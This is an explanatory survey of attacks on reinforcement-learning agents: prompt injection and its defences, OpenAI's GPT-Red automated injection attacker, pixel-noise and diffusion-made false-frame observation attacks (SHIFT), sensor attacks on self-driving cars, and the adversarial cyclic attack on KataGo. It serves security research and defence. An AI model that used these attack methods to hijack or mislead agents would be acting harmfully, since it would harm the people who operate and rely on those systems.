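# Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents that prompt-injection defences do not cover

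## How reinforcement-learning agents work and what prompt-injection defences check

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. An attacker who can tamper with an agent's observations, rewards, training environment or the trained agent itself can make it fail or do something its owner didn't want. People who secure language-model agents have focused much of their effort on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

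### The loop of observation, action and reward

A reinforcement-learning agent might be a robot that carries parcels around an office building. Its cameras and wheel sensors supply an observation, and the robot picks an action, such as driving forward or turning. The building is then in a new state, with the robot a metre further on or a door now shut in front of it. A scoring program issues a number called the reward, which might be 10 when a parcel reaches the right desk and 0 at every other step. Then the cycle repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simpler example, a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many episodes, learns to heat the room when it is cold.

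The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The same command can lead to different states because, for example, wheels slip. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

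Sensors rarely reveal the whole state. The robot, for example, cannot see round corners. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a set of observations O and a time limit T to the tuple, and writes o = O(s) for what the agent receives when the world is in state s. The result is a partially observable MDP. The difference between s and o matters for security because the agent acts on o, regardless of s.

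A policy, π(a | s), is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each observation if the agent has limited sensors. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a run, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of a state, V(s), is the agent's average return if it starts there and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is its average return if it starts in state s, takes action a first and then follows its policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

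For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and two corridors lead to the desk, one taking three moves and the other six. The short corridor yields 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the long one 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 5.9, so the robot should take the short one. If a locked door ends half of all runs through the short corridor with no delivery, its value drops to about 4.1, and taking the long corridor becomes the better policy.

The robot has to estimate these figures from experience or adjust its policy directly. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms that adjust the policy directly, the agent runs its current policy, compares the reward it collected with a baseline, and raises the probability of actions that did better than the baseline while lowering the others. The update uses recorded observations, actions and rewards, so a false reward changes the policy exactly as a true one would.

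### How language models became agents

A language model fits this scheme if we treat the prompt x as the state and the whole answer y as the action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first teach the model to follow requests by showing it examples. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and use these preferences to fit a reward model, a second network that turns a prompt and an answer into a score. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer 1 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores therefore give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model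 to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved at the start of this stage.

The data sets need not be huge. Lambert puts InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, at 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. RLHF in this form is hardly a loop, because the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets one score, and its answer does not affect the next prompt. In MDP terms, T = 1 and there is no discounting.

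Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. According to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), it has become the default wherever a ground truth exists, as in mathematics and code. Training can repeat the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as highly reliable, arguing that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. Even if that is true, whoever supplies the reference answers and unit tests decides which outputs are rewarded.

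Giving a language model tools restores the full reinforcement-learning loop. Zhang and colleagues divide the actions of a tool-using model into text, which does not change the outside world, and structured calls, which fetch information or change something, such as running a search, editing a file or clicking a button. The tool's output becomes the next observation. The environment may give one reward when the task is complete and smaller ones for progress along the way, and the model learns to maximise their discounted sum, as the parcel robot does. Coding agents are the best-known product of this kind of training.

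### Where an attacker can reach the loop

Each part of the loop is a possible attack channel, meaning a part of the interaction that an attacker changes.

| Channel | Parcel robot | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera image, wheel readings | Web page, file, screenshot, tool output |
| Action | Command on its way to the motors | Call on its way to the tool |
| Reward | Score for a delivery | Human rating, reward-model score, test result |
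| Transition | How doors, floors or a simulator respond | How websites, software or a simulator respond |
| Another agent's behaviour | A second robot in the corridor | Another model, or a person, in the same task |
| The policy itself | Controller from an outside supplier | Model weights from an outside supplier |

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most known attacks on deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, alter the state or the agent's observation of it. It reports fewer attacks that alter rewards or actions, and some that alter the network's parameters. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also includes attacks through opponents in a shared game.

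The timing of an attack matters as much as its channel. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, an attacker might lock the door of the short corridor during half of the robot's training runs. The robot learns to go the long way and keeps doing so after the attacker has left. In a test-time attack, the attacker waits until training is over and might then hold a picture of a closed door in front of the robot's camera. This works only while the picture is there, but it needs no access to the training.

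*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that access to training is often hard to get. Most test-time attacks also need some form of access, because they begin with a surrogate, a copy of the victim's policy. The attacker hopes that whatever fools the copy will also fool the original. Building the copy requires the original training environment, a record of what the victim saw and did, or permission to query the victim. Any claim about an attack therefore depends on its threat model, the definition of what the attacker can see, what they can change, when, and for what purpose.

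Small disturbances also matter more in a sequence of decisions than in a single one. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect how it labels the next, but a robot that takes one wrong turn sees different corridors from then on, so its errors compound. Compounding errors are a recurring theme in the literature that *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews.

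### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is one way to attack a language model through its observation channel. The attacker places text or other content in the model's input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. For instance, a user might ask an assistant to summarise their email, and one message might contain a request to forward a confidential file.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the person typing in the chat tries to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, the attack is in third-party content, such as a web page, a document or a tool's output, and the user is also a victim. Jailbreaking differs from both because the user wants something the model should refuse. Refusing the user's request does not solve indirect injection, because the request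 itself, such as summarising an email, is legitimate and still needs to be carried out.

For this reason, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a defence by three rates: how often the attacker's task succeeds (the attack success rate), how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, and how often it does so without an attack.

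Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they process everything as a single sequence of tokens. No reliable mechanism enforces a boundary between the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), explained this at a security conference in June 2026. Poireault (2026) reported the explanation in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

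### What the defences inspect

An input filter examines incoming content before the agent acts on it. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that label each retrieved item as clean or injected, so the system can drop the injected ones. Other defences clean or mark the content instead. Spotlighting transforms retrieved text so that its origin stays visible to the model, but the defence still depends on the model ignoring any instructions in that text. MELON compares the agent's tool calls with those of a hidden second run. All these defences inspect the retrieved content or the model's immediate response to it. They rely on injections looking or behaving enough like the ones their designers anticipated.

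Training the model to ignore injected instructions builds the defence into the policy's weights, with no separate check on the input. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks sources of text by privilege: system messages, then developer messages, user messages and tool responses. The model learns to obey the higher source when two conflict. SecAlign, an academic method, trains the model on preferences between answers so that it favours the one that ignores the injection. This approach assumes that there is an illegitimate instruction to ignore, and that the attacks used in training cover the ways attackers will phrase it.

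Privilege separation prevents the component that reads untrusted content from deciding which actions to take, so the defence does not rely on one model to resist every attack. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that builds on an idea from the software developer Simon Willison. Suppose the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is in a chat channel. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to read the channel, get the address and send the message. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the channel and returns an address. An injection in the channel can corrupt that address, but it cannot add a step to the program.

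Separation alone is not enough, because a false address would still send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and a security policy, which is a rule written by the operator, allows or denies each tool call based on those tags. The check does not depend on how the injection is worded. However, the operator has to write good rules, and the design treats the user's request, the system prompt and the output of certain tools as trusted. CaMeL also checks only one call at a time. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues translates the whole plan into a formal model and checks it before any tool runs. This can catch a plan that isolates a computer from the network without first obtaining approval, but it may also reject some safe plans.

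### The state of these defences in 2026

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *PIArena* that many defences first reported as effective later proved fragile on other data sets and attacks. Much of the problem is the difference between static attacks, which the attacker writes in advance, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises after watching the defended agent respond. Tests by He and colleagues compared the two against seven defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

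The two figures are not fully comparable, though, because the static one covers 420 cases and the adaptive one covers 40 that the team had picked as vulnerable. Some of the rise could therefore come from harder cases rather than better attacks. Still, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences with low static rates, which is a poor result even on vulnerable cases. The team's own method, which trains the agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's task, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

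*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, including large commercial ones, trying to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model.

OpenAI responded by automating the attacker, in work it published in July 2026. GPT-Red is a language model that learns to write prompt injections by playing against other models. In each round, the system picks a task, a defending model and one place where the attack may go, such as a search result. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. It earns a reward if the attack is valid and succeeds, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training then updates both models. OpenAI used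 about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, and it used the resulting attacks to help train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time.

After practising in a simulation, the attacker, GPT-Red, manipulated a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. GPT-5.6 improved in turn. It resisted 95.9% of one class of direct injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, while the older GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. In a re-creation of an earlier competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

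That last figure comes from the same attacker whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on, so an attacker it hadn't trained against might succeed more often. On attacks and task types that OpenAI had deliberately kept out of training, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Noise in the grading sometimes keeps any model from a perfect score. The re-created competition also left out the additional safeguards of a deployed product, which makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. When the team replayed the human-written attacks from the original competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them after a correction for one grading error, but Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

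Training a model on a larger collection of attacks can leave it more vulnerable to new ones than training it on a smaller collection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions against three new kinds of attack. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of cases and the version trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

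Those percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, all known weak spots, which would be weak evidence on its own. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the team's four set-ups. This is probably because an attack tool keeps rewording a trick once it finds one that works, so the agent learns to resist that trick and little else. OpenAI's team had a similar problem when it trained attackers against a single defender, and got more varied attacks by using many defenders. The university researchers rewarded their attack tool for using new techniques. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded against agents trained on its output in under half a percent of attempts, though attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard cases.

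In June, a month before OpenAI published GPT-Red, Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". His assessment still applies because it concerns architecture, which better training does not change. GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection more often, but its input is still one sequence of tokens with no enforced boundary inside it. Fogel was also cautious about simple design rules. One of them, from Meta, allows an agent without human approval at most two of three things: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. According to Poireault's account, Fogel said attacks have already worked with only two present. He urged organisations to limit what a hijacked agent can do by using credentials that expire quickly and monitoring fast enough to stop the agent during an attack.

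## Altered observations: small changes to what an agent sees

An observation attack changes what the agent sees without changing the world itself. Suppose the parcel robot is at the top of a staircase, in state s. Its controller receives s + δ, where δ is the attacker's change to the camera image, and picks the action its policy prescribes for s + δ. The robot carries out that action in the true state s, so if the altered image shows a flat corridor, it drives down the stairs.

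### Pixel noise

A large change δ would be easy to notice, so attackers usually work within a limit, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 1/255 lets each pixel in an ordinary 256-level image change by at most one level, and ε = 15/255 by at most fifteen.

The simplest way to choose δ is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether more brightness would push the agent's network towards or away from the action it would otherwise choose. Every pixel then moves by ε in the harmful direction:

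δ = ε · sign(∇ₛ J(s, a))

Here a is the agent's choice on the true image, and J is the network's error if we treat a as the correct answer. A small change to one pixel has almost no effect, but the attacker changes every pixel in the direction that increases J, and even the small 84-by-84 images that game-playing agents typically use have 7,056 pixels.

Sandy Huang and colleagues showed in 2017 that this works on agents trained with three standard algorithms, according to *RoAd-RL* (2026). Later attackers replaced the single step with many small ones. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), some attackers trained a second reinforcement-learning agent to choose the perturbations, and others found that noise computed on one network can fool a network with a different architecture.

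### Why timing matters

The attacker wants to lower the agent's return over a whole episode, preferably by altering only a few steps, because each altered image is another chance to get caught. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the attacker's problem as follows:

minimise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], where aₜ comes from π(· | sₜ + kₜδₜ) and Σ kₜ ≤ N

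The switch kₜ is 1 at the steps the attacker alters and 0 at all others. N is the maximum number of steps the attacker may alter, and it should be far smaller than the length of the episode.

In the parcel robot example, the damage depends on which steps the attacker chooses. The robot earns a return of 8.1 by delivering through the short corridor. Making it stand still for five steps delays the reward and cuts the return to about 4.8, whereas hiding the staircase for one step at the start cuts it to 0.

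*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduced the tactic of attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action over the others. In five Atari games, this significantly reduced the agents' scores with only 25% of the steps altered. Sun and colleagues' attacker instead trains a model to predict the next state, tries out each possible wrong action in the model, and attacks only if the predicted damage a few steps later exceeds a threshold.

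Tests of the look-ahead attack used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and measured damage by the car's distance from the centre of the road. Altering one step was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. The 2017 rule needed about 80 steps, a fifth of the episode, to do the same harm. It tended to strike on straight road, where the agent strongly preferred one action but could recover from a mistake, rather than near corners, where the look-ahead attack tended to strike.

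To look ahead, the attacker needs a good predictive model, which took about 20 million frames of training data, and a definition of damage for each task. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained an attacking agent whose reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. This agent learned on its own when to attack, and needed between one and five steps to severely impair agents in four simulated robot tasks.

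### False scenes in place of noise

Pixel noise rarely changes what an image shows. In AirSim, a driving simulator, noise with ε = 15/255 is plainly visible as grain, but the image still shows pedestrians on the crossing. A defender can therefore remove the noise and recover the scene. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, which researchers at Tulane and Fudan universities published in November 2025, argues that recent defences owe much of their success to the attacks' inability to change what the image shows.

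The team's own attack, SHIFT, drops the limit on δ. A frame with the pedestrians erased may differ greatly from the true frame pixel by pixel, but it looks normal to anyone who cannot see the street. The team instead asks that a false frame be realistic, meaning close to some frame the environment could produce. Ideally, it should also follow plausibly from the frames before it.

SHIFT makes these frames with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. To train one, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict that noise. The network can then start from pure noise and gradually remove it to produce a new image. SHIFT's network trains on frames from a clean copy of the victim's environment and the four frames and actions that preceded each one, so it learns which frames could come next.

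Left alone, the network would produce something close to the true next frame, which would do no harm. So at each stage of noise removal the attacker nudges the unfinished frame s̃:

s̃ ← s̃ − Γ ∇ Q(s, π(s̃))

Here π(s̃) is the action the agent would take if it saw the false frame, and Q(s, π(s̃)) is the value of that action in the true state. The nudge lowers this value, and Γ sets the nudge's strength. When a car approaches an occupied crossing, the nudge shifts the frame towards one that makes the car drive on.

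A second nudge keeps the false frame realistic, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses clean frames and rebuilds them. It rebuilds strange images badly, so the attacker adjusts the false frame to reduce the rebuilding error. The whole process takes about 0.2 seconds per frame on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, which would be too slow against a vehicle that makes more than five decisions a second.

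The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so the scene stays mostly correct and only a decisive detail changes, such as the pedestrians. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the false frames the agent has already received, so the false frames are consistent with each other. For example, they can show that the car has passed the crossing when it is still approaching.

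### Scores before and after

The team tested SHIFT on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and AirSim. The victims were a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and takes the best one, and five versions of it with defences. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the victim's policy and defence, saw the true state at every moment and could replace any frame. These are the average scores over ten runs when SHIFT-I attacked at every step:

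| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Doom | AirSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| No defence | −21.0 | 12.2 | −318.0 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −20.8 | 19.4 | −337.0 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | 20.2 | −310.0 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −21.0 | 15.0 | −336.0 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −21.0 | 10.6 | −303.0 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −20.6 | 19.2 | −302.0 | 6.2 |

A score of −21 in Pong means losing every point. In the other two Atari games, BankHeist and RoadRunner, every agent scored zero except CAR-DQN, which scored 260 in RoadRunner. Without an attack, the undefended agent scores 13,500 in RoadRunner.

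The first row is for the undefended agent only. A defence can lower an agent's score even when nobody attacks, so some of the drop in the later rows may come from the defence itself. A separate test in Pong avoids this problem by using an agent trained with another algorithm, PPO, and reporting its score under DMBP with and without an attack. The protected agent scored 21.0 without an attack and 20.8 under pixel noise, compared with −21.0 under pixel noise without DMBP. Under SHIFT-I, the protected agent scored −20.0. DMBP therefore protects the agent against pixel noise, as its designers intended, but not against SHIFT-I.

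SHIFT-O is much weaker when it alters only a quarter of the steps. Against DMBP, it left the score at 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in Doom, both fairly close to the undefended agent's normal score, though it still cut the score to −9.8 in Pong and 22.8 in AirSim. SHIFT-I did far more damage at the same nominal rate, but it also feeds the agent generated frames between attacks. These frames keep what the agent sees consistent and are not steered towards bad actions.

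### What the attack does to each defence

Smoothness penalties are the basis of SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN. During training, the developer penalises the agent if a small change to its observation changes its behaviour. In outline, the penalty is

κ · max D(π(· | s), π(· | s + δ)), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where D measures how far apart the two sets of action probabilities are and κ sets the weight of the penalty. WocaR-DQN also estimates the worst return the agent could get under such changes. CAR-DQN works differently: its training targets the largest error in the agent's value estimates, though it too assumes that the attacker stays within ε. These methods help against noise, but SHIFT's frames need not respect that limit. Raising ε would not solve the problem, because a car that behaves the same with and without a pedestrian in front of it is no use to anyone.

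DMBP and DP-DQN both use diffusion models to try to reconstruct the true state. DMBP uses recent observations to estimate the frame the agent should have received. DP-DQN works out which true states are plausible, then acts cautiously given that uncertainty. Both can remove noise because it isn't part of the scene, but a well-made false frame contains nothing that obviously needs removing, and under SHIFT-I the recent observations are false too.

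Another approach is to train the agent on perturbed states, often by training an attacker alongside it. The attacker's strength is hard to set. As *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains, too strong an attack can make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing, and too weak an attack gives little robustness. SHIFT was not tested against two recent defences that model training as a game between agent and attacker, because each needs more than 20 hours of training even on simple tasks without images. The claim that it breaks "all known defenses" is therefore too broad. Still, such training seems unlikely to fully solve the problem. If a false frame of an empty crossing matches a real one, the agent can't tell them apart, and the most it can learn from the frame is to slow down at every crossing.

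Detection did no better in the team's tests. Two detectors that look for unusual jumps between consecutive frames caught strong pixel noise in Freeway but missed both versions of SHIFT. DIRE, a method for recognising images made by diffusion models, flagged 97.6% of ordinary generated frames in Pong but under 4% of SHIFT's. But the team had trained the DIRE detector on ordinary generated frames, so one trained on SHIFT's output might do better.

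SHIFT has a weakness that a defender could use. No attack examined in the SHIFT paper could simultaneously change the important content of a scene, fit the preceding frames and stay close to the real scene. With SHIFT-O, a pedestrian may vanish abruptly from one frame to the next. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps but drifts away from the real scene, so a single true frame could expose it. A second source of information that the attacker doesn't control would therefore help the defender.

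### What a snooping attacker needs to know

Few attackers would have everything that SHIFT assumes. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studies an attacker who cannot see inside the victim's network or use its environment, but can eavesdrop on the signals that pass between them and alter the frames the victim receives. From the intercepted frames and actions, the attacker trains an imitator to predict the victim's next action, then computes noise that fools the imitator and applies it to the victim's input. In four Atari games, this worked about as well as noise from a true copy of the victim trained in the same environment. An attacker who overhears only rewards can train a network to predict how well the game is going, and one who sees only frames can train a network to predict the next frame. Noise from these networks was generally weaker, but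 it still fooled victims whose goals the attacker did not know. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a similar approach for robots, in which the attacker works from recordings of safe behaviour and never queries the victim while preparing the attack.

### How an attacker could reach a car's sensors

All the results so far come from games and simulators, where researchers can overwrite the input directly. In a real car, an attacker has to get a false signal into the system, and research on autonomous driving describes two main ways to do this. One is to tamper with the equipment between the sensor and the policy. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sensors' software and the networks connecting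 the car's components may have security flaws. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which chooses the actions.

The other way is to change what the sensors pick up. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving vehicles. Some researchers put stickers on road signs or placed reflective objects near the road. Others aimed lasers at cameras and at lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, or sent false radio signals to radar. Attacks on cameras mostly used physical objects and often needed no inside knowledge of the system. Attacks on lidar and radar more often interfered with the sensor's signal and assumed full knowledge of the software.

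Most of these studies used recorded data or simulators, and only some included physical tests. They also targeted perception modules, such as sign-recognition software, and fooling one does not prove that a reinforcement-learning policy acting on its output would make a dangerous choice. Demontis and colleagues found six attacks on reinforcement learning that researchers had evaluated on driving tasks, but none had been evaluated on a real vehicle. Only two involved something an attacker could plausibly do on a street, such as painting lines on the road. For the four used after training, it was unclear whether an attacker could compute the changes fast enough to affect a moving car.

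Fooling a self-driving car's image network may not be enough to control the car. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs from a public competition in CARLA, a city-driving simulator. They assumed an attacker who knows the image network and can place a printed pattern at a chosen spot, but cannot touch the car. They recorded the car's view as it drove past the spot and optimised the pattern to work from the angles and distances in those recordings. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three programs.

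Patterns designed to steer the car off course failed at first. In two of the programs, the pattern changed the direction that the image network proposed, but the car did not follow it. A rule overrode the network if its proposed route differed too much from the next GPS target. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in one program, the car left its lane. In the other, the car stayed on course even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns a planned route into steering commands. The team also disabled realistic lighting on the pattern in the simulation, which made the attack easier.

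These findings suggest that SHIFT is not yet practical as a roadside attack. A printed pattern can stop a simulated car, but SHIFT rewrites the whole camera image at every step, so an attacker would need to control the camera, its software or its connection to the policy. A GPS check might expose SHIFT-I, whose false frames could show the car beyond a crossing it had not yet reached. It would not help against SHIFT-O, because GPS does not detect pedestrians. Lidar or radar might help against SHIFT-O, but Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can target several sensors together, and they simulated a combined infrared and lidar attack that creates phantom objects.

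A text filter in front of any of these agents would have found no instructions to flag, because it would have received only pixel values and sensor readings.

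## Adversarial opponents: how weak players beat superhuman Go programs

An adversarial policy is an opponent that an attacker trains to make one particular victim fail. Unlike the observation attacks above, it leaves the victim's input alone. The victim sees the true state of the game, and the opponent makes only moves that the rules allow, but those moves lead to positions in which the victim's policy chooses badly. The victim's training is already over, so this is a test-time attack. (Other opponents plant a backdoor while the victim is still learning.)

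Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced this threat model in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that had learned contact games through practice matches. Some of the adversarial opponents won by behaving strangely. One goalkeeper collapsed on the ground instead of guarding the goal, and the kicker facing it often failed to score. But the victims performed below human level, and an opponent could often beat them by causing small changes in how they moved, so they may have lost simply because they were poor players.

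Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human.

### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills all of a group's liberties captures the group and removes its stones. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

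KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches by playing out promising moves and replies, using the network to assess the resulting positions. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. KataGo learns by playing against itself, called self-play, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game.

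In practice, self-play training does not guarantee that a program is safe from adversarial opponents. It should remove any weakness that a copy of the program can exploit, but it gives the program little practice in positions that it rarely creates for itself. Idealised versions of self-play do provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

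Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access. They also assumed that KataGo's policy stays fixed, as it does when a developer releases a finished model.

A fixed victim makes the attacker's task an ordinary MDP, because the victim's replies become part of the environment. Suppose the attacker plays move a in position s, and call the resulting position sa. The victim then replies with move b, and the attacker next faces position s′. The transition probability is

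P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_v(b | sa), over all replies b that turn sa into s′

where π_v is the victim's policy. If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, the attacker's expected return is its win rate against this one victim. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so nobody can compute the best possible attacker. The win rate of a trained one shows only that the victim is at least that exploitable.

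The team adapted KataGo's training method. The adversary started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and trained only on its own turns, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The team also changed the adversary's search to use KataGo's network for KataGo's turns. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy.

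An untrained adversary that plays random moves would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly. The team therefore trained it first against older, weaker versions that KataGo's developers had published, and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it reached the newest version, they gradually let KataGo search more.

The first successful adversary led KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well, ending the game and winning on points under the scoring rules KataGo was using. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with about 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

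So the team ran the attack again on the patched program, and training produced a completely different strategy, the cyclic attack. This took 2,223 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a single Nvidia V100 chip running for a day), which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which lowers the share to 10%.

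### How the cyclic attack works on the board

The adversary first builds a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, so the ring's liberties start to run out.

KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the adversary's small group inside, which has few liberties. This would give the ring room to survive, and even an amateur would do it. KataGo instead plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring. The ring is usually so large that KataGo cannot recover.

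For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum thread that appears to date from early 2023, a KataGo developer explained that the error occurs because the program rates a ring-shaped group as safer than it is. The program does not make this mistake when a group surrounds enemy stones without forming an unbroken ring. The mistake may arise because the network counts liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. This would work along an ordinary chain, but in a ring the totals could travel all the way round and be added again.

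Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity for a position containing a ring and one in which a single-stone difference broke the ring. The activity was similar until the 26th layer, where a few channels differed sharply. Retraining KataGo against the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. This links the channels to the error, although it doesn't reveal what they calculate.

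### Win rates, and who else can use the attack

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

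The adversary is a bad Go player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the paper's authors, beat it convincingly in a game that the team published under the title *Human games*. The adversary was at some disadvantage, because its search assumed that Wang would play like KataGo. Still, a player that beats KataGo but loses to a novice must be exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo. This rules out the possibility that the team had found a way to train a strong Go program with less compute.

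The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted the other programs' moves. A human can adjust more easily. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games, learned the strategy and used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

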